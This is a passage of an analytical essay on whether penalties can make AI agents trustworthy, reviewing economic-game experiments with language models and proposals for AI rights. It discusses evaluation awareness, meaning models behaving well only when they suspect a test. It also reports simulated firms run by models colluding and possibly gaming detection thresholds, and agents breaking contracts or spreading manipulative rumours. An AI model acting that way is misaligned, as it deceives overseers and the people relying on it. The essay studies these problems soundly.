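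Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than most people expect, even if AI systems become better at everything. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would gain by paying someone $30 to inspect a warehouse, even if it could do the job itself in half an hour. They admit that the rights will do little good if AI systems no longer gain by hiring humans. They also exclude from their argument AI systems so powerful that they would need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them.

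It is also hard to say who would hold the rights. If one copy of an AI signs a contract and another breaks it, a court needs to know whose money to take. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. A fine on their shared property would then affect all of them. It is less clear what should happen if the copies' goals later diverge.

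Salib also discusses objections of this kind in an AXRP interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), including whether companies could profit from AI systems that have rights. A company normally recovers the cost of training a system by selling its work, which would be harder if the system could keep its earnings or work for a rival. And if the company could still adjust the system's weights, it might train the system to sign everything over, so a right to property would give the system little protection.

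Even if all this could be solved, peace wouldn't be certain. Once trade is possible, the game has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual attack, so each side needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would signal an intention to cooperate, and that many small contracts could "build long-run trust". The word "trust" fits Hardin's account, but for Baier, two parties who refrain from destroying each other because trade benefits them more have merely found a sensible way to live with the lack of trust.

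### Penalising the company

For now, it is much easier to penalise an AI company than an AI system. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the European Union's AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company meets the four conditions for deterrence fairly well. It has money, employs lawyers to foresee penalties, usually still exists when they fall due, and can be made to hand over documents. But it can treat a fine as a price. If releasing a model early would bring in €1 billion and the company expects a fine of at most €600 million, the fine alone won't stop it.

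A fine on the company also doesn't deter the agent from opening the owner's private email, unless the agent happens to care about the company's finances. The fine has to work earlier, by giving the company a reason to train the agent properly and check the results. This may serve the owner better than threatening the agent, because an agent with good dispositions needs no threat. But it depends on the company being able to control the agent. Salib and Goldstein think rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

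The fine doesn't compensate the owner either. If the agent sends an electrician to a burst pipe and the water ruins her carpets, she needs her own claim against the company.

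## Artificial agents in games and tests with penalties

A claim against the company would pay for the owner's carpets. But before she gives an AI agent control of her locks and $2,000, she would like to know how such agents behave when they could gain by cheating, and whether a penalty changes that. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the programs that most AI agents now run on, play the economists' games. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it.

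### Offering a model real money

In an early study, *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) put OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 in the trustor's place. Johnson told the model that if it wrote "B", he would buy a certain number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI charged customers. If it wrote "A", he would buy anything from none to three times that number, so writing "A" counted as trusting him. In some versions the payoffs were hypothetical, and in others the number of tokens depended on chance instead of on Johnson.

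| Times the model wrote "A", out of 110 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on Johnson, real payoffs | 103 | 77 |
| Depends on Johnson, hypothetical payoffs | 26 | 45 |
| Depends on chance, real payoffs | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on chance, hypothetical payoffs | 10 | 3 |

The model treated relying on a person differently from gambling, but it is much less clear that the model responded to a real incentive. The money went to OpenAI, and Johnson was still buying the tokens when he and Obradovich wrote the paper. When the model answered, "real" and "hypothetical" payoffs differed only in how Johnson had described them. The size of the stakes (about $5 to $16) made no difference.

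*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that altruism can be mistaken for trust in these games, whether models or people are playing. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that models opened one-shot trust games much as people do, but reciprocated trust quite differently in repeated games. Neither result involves a penalty.

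### Groups that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how many tokens to contribute to its group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. The other group had no rewards or punishments. The researchers didn't tell the models what to aim for.

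| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As a group they contributed less than the others. People in the experiment that this one was based on contributed 18.3 on average.

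The models chose their own groups, so these figures don't show how sanctions affected their behaviour. A model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join the group with sanctions. GPT-4o-mini contributed a good deal although it often chose the group without sanctions, while o3-mini always chose the group with them and contributed only about half its tokens. The models also seldom punished. People punished one another 1.66 times for every reward, but no model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. If the sanctioning group did increase contributions, the rewards may have been the reason.

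In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) avoids the problem of self-selection by comparing games with and without a punishment stage. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the common fund returned 0.4 to each member. With punishment available, a player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly downloadable model family. Punishment lowered contributions in the final round at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, punishment raised them by about 12 tokens.

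There is a simpler explanation for this apparent crowding out. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. A player in such a group already loses 0.6 by contributing a token and now also risks a penalty, so even a selfish player would have reason to contribute less. The largest model did direct its punishments at low contributors, and its contributions fell by only 0.51. Teo also warns that the software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, so some intended penalties may not have been applied.

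### Contracts in the trust game

More recent models cooperate very little when they are told to look after themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four games. One was a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. If the first player invests and the second shares the proceeds, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. Without further arrangements, the newer models nearly always made the selfish choice in all four games. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most games.

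Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation the more profitable choice. In one, the players proposed contracts under which one player would pay another if certain choices were made, voted on the proposals, and decided whether to accept the winning contract. In the trust game, a contract requiring the second player to pay 11 to the first if he keeps everything would be enough, because he would then get 9 by keeping it and 10 by sharing. The table gives averages over all four games, where 0% means that everyone acts selfishly and 100% that everyone cooperates.

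| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record and those of earlier partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record only | 32% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator who can make the choice for players | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

A penalty of this kind clearly works on these models, but it does not seem to produce trust. GPT-5.2, one of the six, classified the reasons the models gave in their written reasoning. The most common were maximising their own points and finding the best response to the other players. A second player who shares because he would otherwise owe 11 gives the first player assurance, but she would have no grounds for relying on him if the contract lapsed, because the same model would probably keep everything without one.

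Still, the researchers had told the models to be selfish. A person who followed the same instruction in a laboratory might be quite generous at home. The experiment shows that the models can pursue an assigned goal under a contract, but it gives little evidence of what they would do for an owner who had told them to look after her house.

### Incentives, imitation or disposition

A model that acts trustworthily in a game with a penalty might be responding to the penalty, or it might be reproducing what people do in such games, since its training text probably includes many reports of economic experiments. Or it might have a stable disposition to be trustworthy, in which case it would act the same way without a penalty. A model could even reproduce the results of Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment in Bonn, returning less money under the threat of a fine, without having any goodwill for the fine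 to weaken.

The contracts in *CoopEval* are the best evidence that models respond to incentives, because the same models changed their behaviour when the payoffs changed. Some of the other results fit less well. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round, using 70%, 80% and 90%. With changing partners, models cooperated more when another round was less likely, although they then had less to lose by cheating. With a fixed partner the chance made little difference, which is consistent with responding to incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for cheating a cooperator and 1 for mutual cheating. By the method used earlier for the repeated trust game, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%, so a sensible player would have cooperated at all three values. A better test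 would include a chance below 50%, such as 40%.

Imitation seems more likely for the models that Teo tested. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as theory predicts. But they didn't start keeping their tokens when a prompt announced the final round, even though nobody could punish them afterwards. Teo infers that they had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and were not working out the consequences. The same penalty also had different effects under different names. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions averaged 10.7 when the prompt called the penalty "punishment" and 5.9 when it called it "points". These results may not hold for stronger models. Teo cites Affonso's study of 25 models, which did turn to selfish play in the last round.

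There is also some evidence that models have stable dispositions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers in their game and retold it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating and o1-mini kept free-riding. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used a trust game to elicit 20 models' initial assumptions about trustworthiness, and found that their answers usually settled within 20 repetitions. But neither study shows that these tendencies would persist if the models were told to be selfish or offered a large enough reward for cheating.

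Some comparisons would help to separate the three explanations.

| Change to the game | If the model responds to incentives | If it imitates human games | If it has a stable disposition to keep faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same payoffs, unfamiliar story | No change | Conduct may change a good deal | No change |
| Penalty rises until cheating no longer pays | Sudden change at that point | Change depends on how familiar the game looks | Little change, because it kept faith already |
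| Penalty applies, but nobody announces it | Change only after it has paid the penalty | Little change at first | No change |
| Penalty ends, and the model is told | Cheating returns | Whatever people usually do in reports of such games | It goes on keeping faith |

The main experiments described so far lack the comparison in the last row, which would be the most useful one to the owner because she wants to know what her agent will do when no penalty applies. This comparison is also simpler to run with models than with people. A model that starts each session without any memory can't react to a fine from an earlier session, so a researcher can compare how the same model plays with and without a penalty. A fine can have a lasting effect only through records that the model carries forward or through further training.

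### When the system recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure this by looking for remarks to that effect in the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

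The 20.6% figure does not show how much good conduct occurred only because the system suspected a test. A system may suspect a test without writing that down, so the true rate of suspicion could be higher. It may also remark that a task looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway. But a rise in the figure during training is worrying, because developers rely on tests to find out what training has done.

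A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates the same difficulty as a sitter who is honest only under a penalty, except that a long record of passed tests may not expose it. The opportunist discussed earlier decided afresh each time whether to keep his promise, so a long enough record would usually expose him. Suppose instead that 50 of 100 AI systems behave well everywhere, 10 recognise every test of a certain kind and pass it, and 40 recognise none and often fail. A developer who runs enough of these tests will catch nearly all of the 40. About 60 systems will then have passed everything. The probability that any one of them is trustworthy will be about 50/60, or 0.83, and more tests of the same kind won't raise it above that.

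The economists' games are probably among the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory has to choose between two letters for a stated number of points. Recognising the test may not make a model look better, since the rational choice in a one-off dilemma, according to textbooks, is to defect. A model that defects in a game might still be reliable with somebody's bank account, and one that cooperates might not be.

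The company could check the house agent's ordinary work by examining one in fifty of its real tasks, picked at random. If the agent can't tell which tasks the company will examine, its conduct in those tasks should be typical of the rest. But an agent that expects retraining or shutdown after a bad result has a reason to behave well in every task, because any of them might be checked. Random checks can therefore give the owner good evidence of how the agent behaves while checks continue, which is what she needs for most purposes, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave if they stopped.

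### Fines for firms run by models

If AI agents buy and sell for their owners, most will deal with agents they have never met, so researchers have started to test rules for such markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two competing firms, each run by a language model and able to produce two goods. The firms can raise their profits at their customers' expense by dividing the market, with each specialising in one good. Cooperation between the firms is harmful here, and the penalties are meant to stop it.

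| Rules | Runs with severe collusion (90 runs each) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the firms' instructions | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that the authority detects the collusion and acts, S is what a firm then expects to lose, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion adds $300 a round to a firm's profit and the authority acts 60% of the time, S must be at least $500. This kind of deterrence very nearly fits the definition of assurance, since, as they note, it can work even if the firms are entirely selfish and haven't accepted the rule.

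The authority also used its penalties often, imposing 427 fines and taking action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because firms under this system also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, whereas the written ban never changed. The authority also detected collusion with much the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score the results, so firms might have learned to keep those figures low, as O'Neill's hospitals might with their waiting lists. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who were testing their own proposal, acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds.

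### Deposits and reputations in a market of agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several arrangements in one market. Eighteen agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. The researchers told them they owed nobody any loyalty. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. During the 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated.

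| Arrangement | Total benefit per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A mediator that can carry out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator that fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court that hears complaints | 852 |
| Agents can pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

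Most of the penalties did worse than no penalty. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the two worst arrangements did far worse than the others. The agents had to pay for each punishment and each complaint, and Ng and Shen think that most left punishing and complaining to others.

The contracts are the closest thing here to the sitter's deposit. An agent that broke one paid its victim 6, twice what a unit of a needed good was worth. Even so, agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due (21.3%). Some of the breaches may have come from the programs that always cheated. The penalty was also the same for every contract, so it was too small for large ones. An agent that owed five units might exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 15 and pay the 6. The result was very different in *CoopEval*, where the models designed the payments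 themselves and contracts ranked first.

In a simulation, the software can deduct the penalty. In a real market, somebody would have to collect it from an agent whose owner may be abroad or impossible to identify, and a deposit paid in advance avoids this problem. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents in such markets should have permanent identities and records that nobody can alter. The agents' agreements could be smart contracts, programs that carry out the agreed terms automatically. A smart contract could hold a deposit and release it on delivery, but it would assure the other party only of what a program can check. It could confirm that a plumber's invoice had been paid, but not that the owner's agent had been sensible to call a plumber.

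Reputation scores helped little in Ng and Shen's market, although they might seem closer to trust because they record an agent's past conduct. Each agent's new score was nine tenths of its old score plus one tenth of its latest result, which counted as 1 for an honest trade and 0 for cheating. An agent that cheated in every tenth trade would keep a score between about 0.85 and 0.94. Newcomers started with a perfect 1, so a program that always cheated would still have 0.59 after five thefts. This may partly explain why the scores helped so little. Starting newcomers at zero would stop cheats from starting with a high score, but honest newcomers might then find nobody to trade with. A newcomer could instead leave a deposit that shrinks as its record grows.

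If the agent keeps faith to protect its score, even an accurate record mostly provides assurance. The record is better evidence of character if it includes trades in which the agent kept faith even though it would have gained more by cheating, after counting the damage to its score. On Hardin's account, the agent could also deserve trust if it, rather than its company, wanted to keep its trading partners. A further difficulty, which doesn't arise with people, is that a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's name, so the new model inherits a good record it did nothing to earn.

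The mediator did best, and it isn't a sanction. When both agents handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, so neither had to trust the other, though both had to rely on the mediator. Ng and Shen then tried to disrupt this market with cheating agents that used a language model to write persuasive messages. The most effective version mentioned a real trade and added a claim about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded honest agents with tempting offers. In the first 50 rounds after the cheats arrived, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, compared with 1,912 when the cheats were simple programs.

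The decline in trades could be a sign that something like trust had mattered to the agents. The mediator would have made the missing trades safe whatever the partner's motives were, so agents that wanted only protection against theft had no reason to care about the rumours. But the large number of offers probably caused some of the decline, and an agent that hears its partner gives better terms to others has a selfish reason to look elsewhere.
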